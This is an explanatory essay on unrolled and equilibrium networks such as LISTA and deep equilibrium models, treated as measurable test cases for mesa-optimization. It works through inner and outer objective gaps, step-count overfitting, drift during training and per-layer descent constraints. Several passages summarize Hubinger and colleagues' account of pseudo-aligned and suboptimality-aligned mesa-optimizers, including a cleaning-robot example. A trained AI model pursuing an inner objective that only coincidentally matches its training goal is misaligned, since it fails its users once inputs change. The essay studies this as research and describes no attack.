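# Unrolled and Equilibrium Networks as Test Cases for Learned Optimization

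## What it means for a network to contain an optimizer

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to lower a score called the loss. After training, most networks compute an output from each input with one fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. Others minimize a function or solve an equation for each new input by repeated small steps, and output the result of the last step. Engineers in signal processing have built networks of this second kind since 2010, hoping to keep the structure of a classical algorithm while using data to tune its details.

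*Deep Unfolding* (Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on these designs, distinguishes optimization for inference, which runs every time a system makes a decision, from optimization for learning, which runs once, during training, and produces a fixed function. A network that contains an optimizer involves both, usually with different objectives. For example, an image-restoration network might be trained to produce pictures close to the true one. The procedure inside it might instead minimize a measure of how poorly a candidate picture explains the blurry one, and a lower value does not guarantee a better picture.

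This arrangement matters to AI safety researchers because they worry that training could produce an optimizer that nobody designed, with an objective that nobody chose. Networks with a built-in optimizer are a more controlled case, in which researchers can see both the training objective and the optimizer's own objective.

### Optimizers found and optimizers built

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Behaviour alone therefore cannot make a system an optimizer. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, because the human who designed it did the optimizing.

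Training a network is a search through possible parameter settings, so the training algorithm is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If the trained network also runs a search, they call that network a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", the opposite of "meta") and its criterion the mesa-objective. Programmers write only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever criterion gave good results in training. The wider literature on nested problems uses plainer names. The outer objective is the loss on which the whole network trains, so it is the same as the base objective, and the inner objective is the function that the procedure inside the network minimizes.

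In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger argued for defining optimizers by their internals because two models can behave identically on the training data, one by searching and the other by using a collection of heuristics, and then behave very differently on new data. The host, Daniel Filan, tested the definition with a toy program for solving mazes. The variable named as its utility holds a function that favours long paths, but the one named as its maximizer holds a routine that minimizes, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger said the program's real objective is the negative of the labelled one. Similarly, a designer who writes "inner loss" next to a line of code has only supplied a label, which may not match the network's real objective.

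Hubinger and colleagues distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-optimization and meta-learning. A meta-optimizer is a system whose assigned task is optimization, such as a learned rule for tuning gradient descent, and they exclude it from their subject. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, can still produce a mesa-optimizer. They cite work by Duan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, who each trained a network across many reinforcement-learning environments until, according to those researchers, the network carried out its own learning procedure. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues considered this the closest that existing research had come to producing a mesa-optimizer.

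The other related case is an optimizer that the designers build in. TreeQN, a game-playing agent, runs a tree search over predicted future states to help estimate the value of each action, and Hubinger and colleagues describe it as an optimizer by design. Universal Planning Networks have gradient descent built into them. In hard-coded optimization, the designers supply the search and the learned part of the system supplies only the objective. Hubinger and colleagues raise this as a possible safety measure, though at one point they call the resulting system a mesa-optimizer too. *MesaNet* (2025) stretches the word further, using "Mesa layer" for a component that its designers specified in full and that solves its inner problem with a standard numerical method. It is clearer to keep "mesa-optimizer" for optimizers that arise through training without being designed in, and to call the rest hard-coded.

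### One problem inside another

All the hard-coded systems fit one template. Write θ for the parameters that training adjusts, z for the quantity that the inner procedure works on, E(z, θ) for the inner objective and L for the outer objective. Training looks for

$$\min_\theta \; L\big(z_N(\theta)\big), \qquad z_{k+1} = z_k - \eta\,\nabla_z E(z_k,\theta), \qquad k = 0,\dots,N-1.$$

The second part is gradient descent. The gradient ∇E points in the direction in which E rises fastest, so each step moves z a little way in the opposite direction, and the step size η sets how far. After N inner steps the procedure stops and z_N is the output. (E normally depends on the input as well, which the formula omits to stay short.)

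Shlezinger and colleagues give the example of sharpening low-resolution images, where z is a coded description of a sharp image. The inner objective is the squared difference between the observed low-resolution image and a blurred, shrunken version of the image z describes, plus a penalty that favours descriptions with few non-zero entries. The parameters θ can include the blur model, the coding scheme and the weight of the penalty. The outer objective compares the result with the true sharp image, which is available only during training.

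The learned parameters can also be in the update step instead of in E. This is the case in a learned optimizer, which is a trained update rule for training other networks. Here z is the full set of weights of the network being trained, and E is that network's ordinary training loss. *Celo2* (2026) states the problem of learning such a rule in the same two-level form, with an outer loss that averages the inner loss over the whole inner run or, less often, takes only its final value.

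Gradient descent stops moving where the gradient is zero, so the minimizer of a well-behaved E is a fixed point of the gradient step, meaning a value that the step leaves unchanged. If every step multiplies the distance between any two values by at most some factor ρ below 1, there is exactly one fixed point, and the error after k steps is at most ρ^k times the initial error. Some networks dispense with E and define their output directly as the fixed point z = T(z, θ) of a layer T. Without E, we can still measure the residual, T(z, θ) − z, which is zero at the solution.

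When the inner search stops after N steps, the best θ depends on N. Hubinger and colleagues describe the same nested structure for mesa-optimizers, with a policy chosen to maximize the mesa-objective inside a search for parameters that maximize the base objective, but they assume for simplicity that the inner search succeeds completely, whereas real networks stop early. Ramzi, Ablin and colleagues (2023), in *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning*, separate the ideal problem, in which the outer loss is evaluated at the exact solution z*(θ), from the practical one, in which it is evaluated at z_N(θ). *Learning Variational Models with Unrolling and Bilevel Optimization* (2022) likewise describes the N-step version as a surrogate for the original problem.

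A made-up scalar example shows that the ideal and two-step problems can have different solutions. Let E = ½(z − θ)², which has its minimum at z = θ, and let the right answer be 3, so that L = ½(z − 3)². The network starts from z = 0 and takes two gradient steps of size ½ on E. Each step halves the distance to θ, so the output is ¾θ. Training on the ideal problem would set θ = 3, but training on the two-step problem sets θ = 4, because ¾ of 4 is 3. The outer loss L is then zero, even though the minimum of E is at 4.

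### Sending the outer gradient through the inner problem

Training θ requires knowing how the output changes when θ changes, which is usually computed by backpropagation. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (Tao, Tong and Tan, 2026) illustrates backpropagation on the function ½‖Ax − b‖². The forward pass multiplies x by the matrix A, subtracts b, and takes half the squared length of the result. The backward pass goes through these operations in reverse and multiplies their derivatives together. The derivative of half the squared length is Ax − b, the subtraction leaves this unchanged, and the multiplication by A contributes a factor of Aᵀ, so the gradient with respect to x is Aᵀ(Ax − b).

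N steps of gradient descent are also just a chain of simple operations, so backpropagation can run through them as if they were N layers. This is unrolling, and a network built that way is an unrolled network. If T is the step and D_k is the derivative of z_k with respect to θ, then

$$D_{k+1} = \partial_z T(z_k,\theta)\, D_k + \partial_\theta T(z_k,\theta).$$

Each step carries forward the sensitivity from the previous step and adds its own direct dependence on θ. In the example, D goes from 0 to ½ to ¾. The backward pass needs every intermediate z, so memory use grows in proportion to N.

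Implicit differentiation avoids the chain by using the equation that the solution satisfies. At the exact minimizer z*(θ) the gradient of E is zero, and it stays zero as θ varies and z* moves with it. Differentiating that statement gives

$$\nabla^2_{zz}E \;\frac{dz^*}{d\theta} + \nabla^2_{z\theta}E = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dz^*}{d\theta} = -\big(\nabla^2_{zz}E\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{z\theta}E .$$

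The first matrix holds the curvature of E in z, and the second measures how the slope in z changes with θ. For a fixed point z = T(z, θ), the same reasoning gives (I − ∂_zT)⁻¹ ∂_θT. *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation* (Blondel, Berthet and colleagues, 2021) derives both formulas from one general rule for the root of an equation, and notes that using a gradient step as T gives the minimizer's formula, since the step size cancels. The method needs E to be smooth and its curvature matrix to be invertible, but it works with any solver and stores none of the solver's steps. Software solves a linear system instead of forming the inverse.

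Unrolling gives the exact derivative of the network's output, z_N, while implicit differentiation gives the derivative of z*, which the network never quite reaches. In practice, programmers evaluate the implicit formula at z_N and accept the error. In the example, implicit differentiation gives 1 and unrolling gives ¾.

The unrolled derivative converges to the implicit one as N grows, but it can first move away from it. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) studies a case where this happens, using gradient descent on a least-squares problem whose penalty weight is the parameter. The paper's bound on the derivative's error contains a term proportional to kρ^(k−1), which rises before it falls. With ρ = 0.9, this term peaks at nine or ten steps, an ordinary depth for an unrolled network. Leaving the early steps out of the derivative reduces this effect and saves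 memory.

Neither unrolling nor implicit differentiation would have fixed the small example. At θ = 4 the output is already 3 and the outer loss is flat, so both methods return a gradient of zero. Ramzi and colleagues also conclude from their theoretical analysis that the choice between the two methods does not decide whether a network becomes tuned to its number of inner steps.

### The solution gap and the objective gap

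The solution gap is the distance between the procedure's output and the true minimizer of the inner objective. The objective gap is the distance between that minimizer and the output that is best under the outer objective. In the example, the output is 3, the minimizer is 4 and the right answer is 3. Both gaps equal 1, and they cancel because the procedure stops short of the minimizer by the same amount that the minimizer exceeds the right answer.

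These terms are not standard, but machine translation has used closely related ones for years. A translation model assigns a probability to every possible output sentence, and a search procedure looks for the most probable one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds the most probable translation and ran it on 2,169 English sentences for translation into German. The usual approximate method, beam search, keeps only a handful of partial translations at a time. When it kept ten, it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences but still scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The exact search scored only 2.1, and for 51.8% of the sentences the most probable translation was empty. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such a model needs "just the right amount of beam search errors".

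That model was not trained through its search procedure, so the cancellation came partly from luck and partly from how people usually choose beam sizes. When the outer objective does act through the inner steps, training can produce the cancellation itself. Ramzi and colleagues explain that if θ is flexible enough, training can tune z_N to reach the lowest possible outer loss, and any other number of steps can then only match that loss or do worse. This is called step-count overfitting. Shlezinger and colleagues view early stopping more favorably, because the inner objective is often a simplified stand-in for the real task, so failing to minimize it need not hurt performance.

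Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. They call it suboptimality aligned if it does well in training only because some defect keeps it from pursuing its own objective properly. Their example is a cleaning robot that wants less stuff to exist and wrongly believes that the dirt it collects is destroyed. The two-step network with θ = 4 has the same structure, but without wants or beliefs.

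### Four checks

The most direct check is whether the output minimizes the inner objective. An experimenter can compare the output with the result of running the solver much longer, or record E after every step. Often the output is not a minimizer. Porras-Valenzuela, Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers*, remark that networks designed as descent algorithms do not descend steadily from layer to layer once trained. A large solution gap alone is weak evidence about how well the network performs its task.

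Changing the number of inner steps with θ frozen is more informative, because it shows whether lowering the inner objective E also lowers the outer loss L. If extra steps lower E and raise L, the inner minimizer is a worse answer than the original stopping point, or at least lies in a direction that makes the answer worse. In the two-step example, the next outputs are 3.5 and 3.75, and the outer loss rises from 0 towards 0.5. If extra steps lower both, the network just needed more steps. Ramzi and colleagues found no benefit from extra steps in one family of networks and a clear benefit in meta-learning, so there is no general rule for what extra steps will do.

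Both of these checks assume that the inner objective does what its label suggests. Reversing or removing the objective tests that assumption. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, retrained sequence models with the inner step reversed so that it increased the inner loss, and the models did about as well at their tasks as before. Flipping the sign in a trained network without retraining would probably ruin its performance whatever the inner objective was doing, because the surrounding parameters had adapted to the original sign. Retraining lets them adapt to the new sign, so the test can show whether the network needs that particular objective or just some update.

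The remaining check is to change the inputs, by adding noise, using larger problems, or taking data from another source. There is no reason to expect two gaps that cancel on the training data to cancel elsewhere. Suppose a new input makes E 1.5 times as steep but leaves its minimum at 4 and the right answer at 3. The same two steps now reach 3.75, so the output is off by three quarters of the objective gap, even though θ has not changed.

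### Why study optimizers that somebody installed

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that it would be hard to tell whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer, since "optimizer" has no general and precise definition and the insides of networks are hard to read. Asked on the AXRP podcast how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said he had no idea. A network with an explicit inner procedure avoids most of this trouble because the search is written in its code. Researchers can write down the inner objective, evaluate it at every step, find its true minimizer on small problems, and measure how far the network is from it. Very few other examples in the debate about learned objectives can be measured this way.

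Designers built the optimizer into these networks, so the networks cannot show whether training produces optimizers unasked, which is half of what the 2019 paper was about. They are relevant to the other half, which is what happens to an inner objective when training rewards only the output. If designers fix E in advance and train only the steps, training has little opportunity to distort the objective. The comparison with a mesa-objective is closer when E itself is learned, because training can then shape it. The inner problems are also small, such as producing a cleaner image or a better fit to some data, and far from the plans that safety researchers worry about.

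Most studies measure a gap only in the finished network, which shows that a mismatch exists but not how it developed. The gap may have been present at random initialization and shrunk since, opened early in training and stayed the same size, or grown with every update. Only the last two cases count as drift, which is the opening or widening of a gap through training, and establishing drift requires measurements taken during training.

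In *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021) measured the residual during training for deep equilibrium models, which compute their output from a fixed point of one repeated layer. On an image-classification task, the residual grew during training while performance improved, which reflects drift in the solution gap. By the end of training, networks of this type can need more than three times as many iterations to reach a given precision as they did earlier. A version trained with a penalty that kept the layer stable reached roughly the same accuracy, so the drift was not necessary for good performance.

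## Sparse coding networks, where the inner objective is known in advance

Both gaps are easiest to measure in networks for sparse recovery. Engineers had settled on the inner objective years before anyone built a network around it. The objective is convex, so it has no misleading local minima, and a standard solver can find its minimizer to high precision. In simulations, the experimenter also knows the true signal, having generated it.

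### The Lasso and the algorithm that minimizes it

The task is to recover an unknown list of numbers x from measurements y = Ax + noise, where the matrix A describes the measuring device. Medical imaging and wireless communication both involve versions of it. There are fewer measurements than unknowns, so infinitely many candidates fit the data. Engineers choose among them by assuming that x is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. Penalizing the number of non-zero entries leads to a combinatorial search that is too slow for large problems, so the usual method penalizes the sum of their absolute values instead. Statisticians call the resulting objective the Lasso:

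$$E(z) = \tfrac12\|y - Az\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

As in the image-sharpening example of the previous section, the first term is a squared error and the second is a penalty weighted by λ. The penalty shrinks large entries as well as small ones, so the Lasso minimizer usually differs from the true signal even without noise. If the outer objective measures closeness to the true signal, there is an objective gap before training starts.

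The absolute value has a kink at zero, which rules out plain gradient descent. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) deals with the two terms in turn. It first takes a gradient step of size η on the squared error, which gives an intermediate point r. Then, for each entry, it finds the number u that minimizes ½(u − r)² + ηλ|u|, a compromise between staying near r and being small. The solution is to move r towards zero by ηλ and stop if it gets there, an operation called soft-thresholding. One full step is

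$$z_{k+1} = S_{\eta\lambda}\big(z_k + \eta A^\top(y - Az_k)\big), \qquad S_t(r) = \mathrm{sign}(r)\max(|r|-t,\,0).$$

This step leaves a point unchanged exactly when the point is a Lasso minimizer, whatever the step size. ISTA converges to a minimizer for any η up to 1/c, where c is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, the steepest curvature of the squared error. Convergence can be slow, since the general guarantee is only that the excess loss after k steps falls at least as fast as a constant times 1/k.

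### Turning the steps into layers

Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, wanted to solve the Lasso problem fast enough for real-time pattern recognition. In sparse coding, y is an image patch, the columns of A are a dictionary of image features, and z describes the patch using only a few of those features. There is no true z to recover, so the Lasso minimizer is the right answer by definition.

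Multiplying out the ISTA step gives

$$z_{k+1} = S_t\big(W_1 y + W_2 z_k\big), \qquad W_1 = \eta A^\top,\quad W_2 = I - \eta A^\top A,\quad t = \eta\lambda .$$

This has the form of a neural network layer, with two matrix multiplications, an addition and a simple nonlinear function. Gregor and LeCun fixed the number of steps and made W₁, W₂ and the threshold t trainable. They trained the resulting network, which they named LISTA (learned ISTA), to reproduce optimal codes they had computed beforehand with a slower solver. Its layers share one set of weights, while most later versions give each layer its own.

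On patches of natural images, with codes of 100 numbers, LISTA had a squared error of 1.50 after one step and 0.52 after seven. FISTA, an accelerated form of ISTA, had an error of 21 after one step and needed 18 steps to match one step of LISTA, or 35 steps with codes of 400 numbers. Gregor and LeCun explained that LISTA needs fewer steps because it only has to work on inputs like those in its training data, while a general solver has to work on all inputs. They also warned that running the network for more steps than it was trained for is not guaranteed to produce the optimal code.

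The outer objective here is the distance to the inner minimizer, so there is no objective gap, and training works only on the solution gap. A second experiment in the same paper used the codes to recognize handwritten digits, and there a lower inner loss did not always mean a lower outer loss. Gregor and LeCun stopped coordinate descent, a solver that changes one entry at a time, after various numbers of steps and trained a classifier on the unfinished codes. Going from one step to five cut the squared distance to the optimal code from 370 to 31.7, but raised the classification error from 5.53% to 6.71%. The error fell to 2.57% at fifty steps and 2.15% at full convergence. Solving the inner problem fully therefore improved classification, although comparing only one step with five would have suggested the opposite.

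### A one-dimensional example

With a single unknown, A = 1, an input of 2 and a penalty of λ = 0.5, the inner objective is ½(2 − z)² + 0.5|z|, which has its minimum at z = 1.5. The true value is 2, so the objective gap is 0.5.

Starting from 0, the gradient part of the first ISTA step moves to 2η and the threshold takes off 0.5η, which leaves 1.5η. A step size of 1 therefore solves the Lasso exactly, in one step. Now suppose that the network has only this one step and that training adjusts η to bring the output close to 2. At η = 1 the output is too low, so training raises η until it reaches 4/3, where the output is 2 and the outer loss is zero. Running the trained network for longer at the same step size gives these values:

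| Inner steps | Output z | Inner loss | Outer loss, ½(z − 2)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 (as trained) | 2 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.889 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 0.877 | 0.099 |
| many | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The inner loss falls at every step, so the procedure is still minimizing the Lasso, but the outer loss is lower after the first step than after any later one. The minimum stays at 1.5, so training can change only where the procedure stops, whereas in the previous section's two-step example it could move the minimum of E itself. As training raises η from 1 to 4/3, the solution gap grows steadily from 0 to 0.5, where it cancels the objective gap. This is a small case of drift.

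As in the two-step example, the cancellation depends on the input. Suppose there is no noise, so the true value equals the input. For any input above 0.5, the exact Lasso solution is too low by 0.5. The trained network's error is a third of the distance between the input and 2, so it is more accurate than the exact solver for inputs between 0.5 and 3.5, and less accurate above 3.5. For an input of 5, for example, it returns 6.

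### Training on the true signal or on the Lasso

Nagahisa, Hayakawa and Iiguni (2025), in *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery*, made the same comparison with hundreds of unknowns. Their signals had 300 entries, about a tenth of them non-zero, and the network received 210 noisy measurements. It ran up to 120 ISTA steps, and training adjusted only the step sizes. They trained one version to minimize the squared distance to the true signal (supervised) and the other to minimize the Lasso objective, which requires no true signals (unsupervised). They tested both on 100 new matrices with 100 signals each.

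The supervised network's final estimates were closer to the true signals than plain ISTA's, but they did not minimize the Lasso objective. The unsupervised network reached nearly the same solution as plain ISTA in fewer steps.

Every layer of the supervised network was still an ISTA step on the original Lasso, and the Lasso minimizer was a fixed point of every layer, but the learned step sizes did not bring the estimate to that minimizer. They were large for about the first 20 steps and small after that. With more layers, the one-dimensional network could do the same by taking one step of size 4/3 to reach 2 and then steps of almost zero to stay there. In the unsupervised network, the step sizes zigzagged around 2.1/c for the first 40 steps, where 1/c is the standard step size. A step size of 2.1/c was roughly the largest constant value at which ISTA still converged in most runs.

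Training started from the standard step size, so the plain ISTA baseline is the same as the untrained network. The baseline came close to the Lasso minimum and the supervised network did not, so the solution gap arose during training. This is evidence of drift, though it comes from only two points, before and after training.

The result changed when Nagahisa and colleagues replaced the Lasso penalty with a penalty on the number of non-zero entries. The corresponding algorithm is iterative hard thresholding (IHT), which leaves an entry unchanged if it exceeds a cutoff and otherwise sets it to zero. This objective is not convex, and plain IHT can get stuck in a poor local minimum. Networks trained either way reached lower values of the inner objective than plain IHT and came closer to the true signals, with little difference between the two kinds of training. The researchers suggest that the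 larger learned steps help the procedure escape poor minima.

A smaller objective gap probably contributes as well. In the one-dimensional example, replacing the penalty 0.5|z| with a fixed penalty of 0.5 for any non-zero z moves the minimizer from 1.5 to the true value, 2, because the penalty no longer depends on the size of z. Training on the true value then doesn't push the procedure away from the minimum.

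Nagahisa and colleagues also changed the number of non-zero entries and the amount of noise without retraining the networks. The errors of both trained ISTA networks grew as the problems became harder, but neither network collapsed. The unsupervised IHT network still had lower error than plain IHT in most conditions. With many more non-zero entries or much more noise, the supervised IHT network's error rose sharply and ended far above that of plain IHT.

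Under the training conditions, supervised ISTA visibly failed to minimize its inner objective, while supervised IHT reached a better inner loss than the algorithm it came from. Someone who saw only those results would probably have judged ISTA the more fragile network, but it generalized well and IHT did not. The researchers leave the mechanism to future work, but convexity may be part of it. With the Lasso, which is convex, badly chosen steps usually leave the estimate somewhere on the way to the one minimum. With IHT's nonconvex penalty, steps tuned to one kind of problem can end in a poor local minimum on another.

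### What the last layers have to look like

LISTA has more freedom than these step-size networks, because its learned matrices need not correspond to any Lasso problem at all. Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019), in *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, worked out what such a network must look like if it does solve the Lasso. They considered layers of the form

$$z_{k+1} = S_{\beta\lambda}\big(z_k + \eta W^\top(y - Az_k)\big),$$

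where W is a learned matrix of the same shape as A, and η and β are learned numbers that scale the step and the threshold. Setting W = A and β = η gives ISTA.

Their theorem mainly assumes that the layer parameters converge to limits W\*, η\* and β\* as the network gets deeper, and that the output converges to a Lasso solution. The output must converge uniformly over all inputs for which the largest entry of Aᵀy has size one. If the columns of A have length one and no two are duplicates, then η\*W\* = β\*A. Substituting this into the layer gives an ISTA step of size β\*, so the last layers only have to learn a step size.

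The proof uses inputs whose Lasso solution is easy to write down. Let aⱼ be column j of A, and take the input y = aⱼ + ε, where ε is small and at right angles to aⱼ. The solution has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 − λ, in position j, and the part of the input that it leaves unexplained is λaⱼ + ε. In the limit, a layer must leave this solution unchanged, since otherwise the output would keep moving. The gradient part of the step adds to entry j and the threshold subtracts from it, so the two amounts must be equal:

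$$\eta\, w_j^\top(\lambda a_j + \varepsilon) = \beta\lambda .$$

This has to hold for every small ε perpendicular to aⱼ, so column wⱼ has no component in any of those directions and must lie along aⱼ. Setting ε to zero then fixes its length, giving ηwⱼ = βaⱼ. The same argument applies to every column.

Ablin and colleagues checked the prediction on a 40-layer LISTA with 20 unknowns, trained on the Lasso objective. In the deeper layers, ηW did approach βA. They therefore proposed networks that learn only step sizes, the design that Nagahisa and colleagues later used. In tests with 256 unknowns, the step-size network solved the Lasso better than full LISTA when the penalty was high and worse when it was low. With a high penalty, few entries are non-zero, so only a few columns of A contribute. The curvature along those columns is lower than c, so larger steps are safe.

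The theorem concerns the limit of infinite depth and does not restrict the early layers. It also assumes convergence for every input of the standard scale, a much stronger condition than low average loss on training data. A ten-layer network can have a low Lasso loss and weights very different from A.

The theorem does not apply to networks trained on true signals, because their outputs approach the true signal instead of the Lasso solution, which violates its second assumption. Ablin and colleagues note that ISTA itself does not in general converge to the answer that such training rewards. They list 15 earlier networks of this family, of which 13 used supervised training. However, supervised training puts a network outside the theorem only when the targets are not Lasso minimizers. Gregor and LeCun used Lasso minimizers as targets, so their training did reward solving the Lasso.

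### Thresholds that shrink to zero

*Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proves a theorem for the case where the targets are true signals. LISTA's thresholds must shrink to zero as depth grows if there is no noise, the matrices W₂ stay bounded, and the outputs converge uniformly to the true signal for all signals that are sparse enough and not too large.

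In the main step of the proof, a late layer must reproduce both a signal x and 2x. Doubling the signal doubles the measurements and therefore everything the layer computes before the threshold. The threshold subtracts the same amount in both cases, so both outputs can be right only if that amount is zero.

The lecture notes *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (Melnyk and Neumayer, 2026) discuss why this looks paradoxical, given that ISTA is a special case of LISTA and works with a constant threshold. They explain that ISTA converges to the Lasso minimizer, which is generally not a solution of the original problem. To reach a solution, the penalty has to vanish. A common strategy is to reduce it by hand, solving the Lasso, cutting the penalty to a tenth, and solving again from the previous answer. Chen and colleagues similarly describe the learned thresholds as a path of Lasso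 penalties. When they trained a 16-layer LISTA on noiseless signals with 500 entries, the thresholds fell towards zero from layer to layer.

Chen and colleagues proved that, for sparse enough signals, there are weights and thresholds for which the error shrinks by a constant factor per layer, down to a level set by the noise. ISTA with a fixed penalty cannot do this, because a small penalty makes it slow and a large one makes it inaccurate. Shlezinger and colleagues caution that such results don't guarantee ordinary training will find the right parameters, although it came close in Chen and colleagues' simulations.

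The inner objective of a network like this is hard to identify. Once the threshold reaches zero, a layer no longer promotes sparsity, and it leaves unchanged any of the infinitely many vectors that fit the measurements exactly. The sparsity of the final answer comes from earlier layers, where the threshold was still high. The network's output is not the unique solution of any single layer's objective, nor is it a solution of the Lasso that the designers started from. Melnyk and Neumayer say that using separate parameters for each step amounts to using a different penalty each time, so one can no longer interpret the network as optimizing a fixed loss. Shlezinger and colleagues describe the same property as a benefit, because the network learns from data what to optimize at each step as well as how to optimize it.

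The step-size networks are an intermediate case. Their threshold is ηλ with λ fixed, so they can lower it only by taking smaller steps. This fits the small late steps that Nagahisa and colleagues found after supervised training. However, their measurements were noisy, and the theorem does not strictly apply here.

ALISTA, a variant of LISTA, shows that the form of a layer can be misleading about the network's objective. It computes W from A before training, so that each column of W overlaps as little as possible with the non-corresponding columns of A, and then learns only two numbers per layer. Melnyk and Neumayer report that it matches full LISTA in practice. But it did not converge when Ablin and colleagues trained it on the Lasso objective, because W is not a multiple of A. Their theorem shows that the Lasso solutions are therefore not fixed points of the layers, whatever the two numbers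 are. The code looks almost identical to ISTA, so a programmer reading it would probably mistake the Lasso for its objective.

### Learned step sizes on unfamiliar problems

Step-size networks trained on the Lasso itself reach the same minimum as ISTA, and they held up when Nagahisa and colleagues changed the test conditions, but *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026) reports a less reassuring test. ISTA step sizes learned on Lasso problems with a fixed matrix performed significantly worse on signals with a larger variance than in training. They still solved many of the new problems well, and the authors infer that they diverged on a small number of others.

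Ablin and colleagues' analysis suggests a reason. Learned steps can be larger than 1/c because only a few entries are non-zero at a time. Larger signals push more entries over the threshold, so the network uses more columns of A and the curvature rises. Steps that were safe in training may then overshoot by more each time. With a step size of 3, for example, repeated steps in the one-dimensional network give 4.5, −1.5, 7.5, −7.5 and then 19.5. Unlike the cancelling gaps, this divergence also makes the result worse on the inner objective. An average over test problems could hide the divergence or be dominated by a few bad cases.

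One remedy is to train for more than the average case. In the same experiment, step sizes trained to be robust to shifts in the problem distribution did not produce these outliers. *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* (2025) computes a worst-case guarantee. For given learned step sizes and momentum values, its method solves a separate optimization problem to find the worst possible result after a fixed number of steps across a class of convex problems. Training then adjusts the values until that worst case meets a chosen target. This guarantee limits how badly the network can do on its inner objective, including on problems unlike those it trained on. It does not affect the objective gap, so in the one-dimensional example a network with a perfect guarantee would still return 1.5.

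## Networks forced to lower the inner objective at every layer

A worst-case guarantee on the final result does not constrain a network's earlier layers. In *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks*, Hadou, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro (2023) trained a ten-layer LISTA to reproduce Lasso solutions for small greyscale photographs. They had computed each solution beforehand with 10,000 ISTA steps. The network's final outputs were almost exactly right, but nearly all the improvement happened in two of the ten layers. Across the other eight, the distance to the solution and the Lasso objective barely changed.

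They also unrolled gradient descent on a least-squares problem, with a small neural network computing the update in each layer. The estimate moved in apparently random directions until the last one or two layers, when it jumped close to the minimum. When the researchers added noise at the third step, the trained network finished farther from the minimum than it had started, while ordinary gradient descent recovered.

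The outer objective depends only on the last output, so training does not reward progress in earlier layers. Like the original LISTA, this network had no objective gap, and it had almost no solution gap on familiar inputs. Someone who measured only these two gaps would think it was a good optimizer, although its middle layers hardly optimize.

### A descent condition for each layer

Hadou and colleagues therefore added a condition for every layer. In one version, the gradient of the inner objective E must shrink from layer to layer:

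$$\operatorname{avg}\,\|\nabla E(z_l)\| \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)\,\operatorname{avg}\,\|\nabla E(z_{l-1})\| .$$

z_l is the output of layer l, and the average is over training inputs and random starting points. The other version, which they used for LISTA, replaces the size of the gradient with the distance to the known solution. They set ε to 0.05, so each layer had to remove at least 5% of the remaining distance. Over ten layers that forces a reduction of only about 40%, so any further reduction has to come from the ordinary training loss.

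To impose the conditions, they gave each layer a multiplier λ_l, a non-negative number that sets the penalty for breaking its condition. Training then works on the sum

$$L + \sum_l \lambda_l\,\big(\text{left side} - \text{right side of layer } l\text{'s condition}\big).$$

Each training step first adjusts the network's weights to lower this sum. It then raises the multiplier of every layer that violates its condition and lowers the others, but never below zero. The penalty on a layer keeps growing until the layer meets its condition. The researchers also added noise to each layer's input during training, so that a layer had to make progress from many points, not only from where the previous layer usually stopped.

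If this training succeeds, and under assumptions about smoothness, network flexibility and sample size, each layer meets its condition up to an error ζ with probability 1 − δ. Hadou and colleagues prove that, as the number of layers grows,

$$\operatorname{avg}\,\min_{k\le l}\|\nabla E(z_k)\| \quad\text{eventually falls to at most}\quad \frac1\varepsilon\Big(\zeta + \frac{\delta M}{1-\delta}\Big),$$

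where M is an upper limit on the gradient. The guarantee covers the best layer so far, which need not be the last, and it concerns unlimited depth, while the trained networks had five or ten layers. With ε at 0.05, it also multiplies the errors in the bracket by twenty. For inputs from a different source, the bracket gains a term proportional to the distance between the two input distributions, so the guarantee weakens as the inputs become less familiar.

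Lowering the inner objective at every layer is also a weaker property than reaching its minimum. The two-step network from the first section, which learned θ = 4, halves its gradient at each step. It would pass this test but stops before reaching its inner minimum.

### The effect on accuracy and robustness

On ordinary images, the constrained LISTA was as accurate as the standard one, but it approached the solution gradually. Hadou and colleagues then added noise to the images and recomputed the Lasso solutions. The standard network was farther from the new solutions than the constrained one at every noise level, and the gap grew with the noise. Standard LISTA trained with the same layer noise, but without the descent conditions, did little better on the noisy images than the original standard network, which suggests that the conditions made the constrained network more robust.

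In another run they exempted the first layer from the constraint, hoping it would take a large step toward the solution and leave the rest to descend. Instead, it moved away from the solution and raised the Lasso objective, and the constrained layers then offset the increase.

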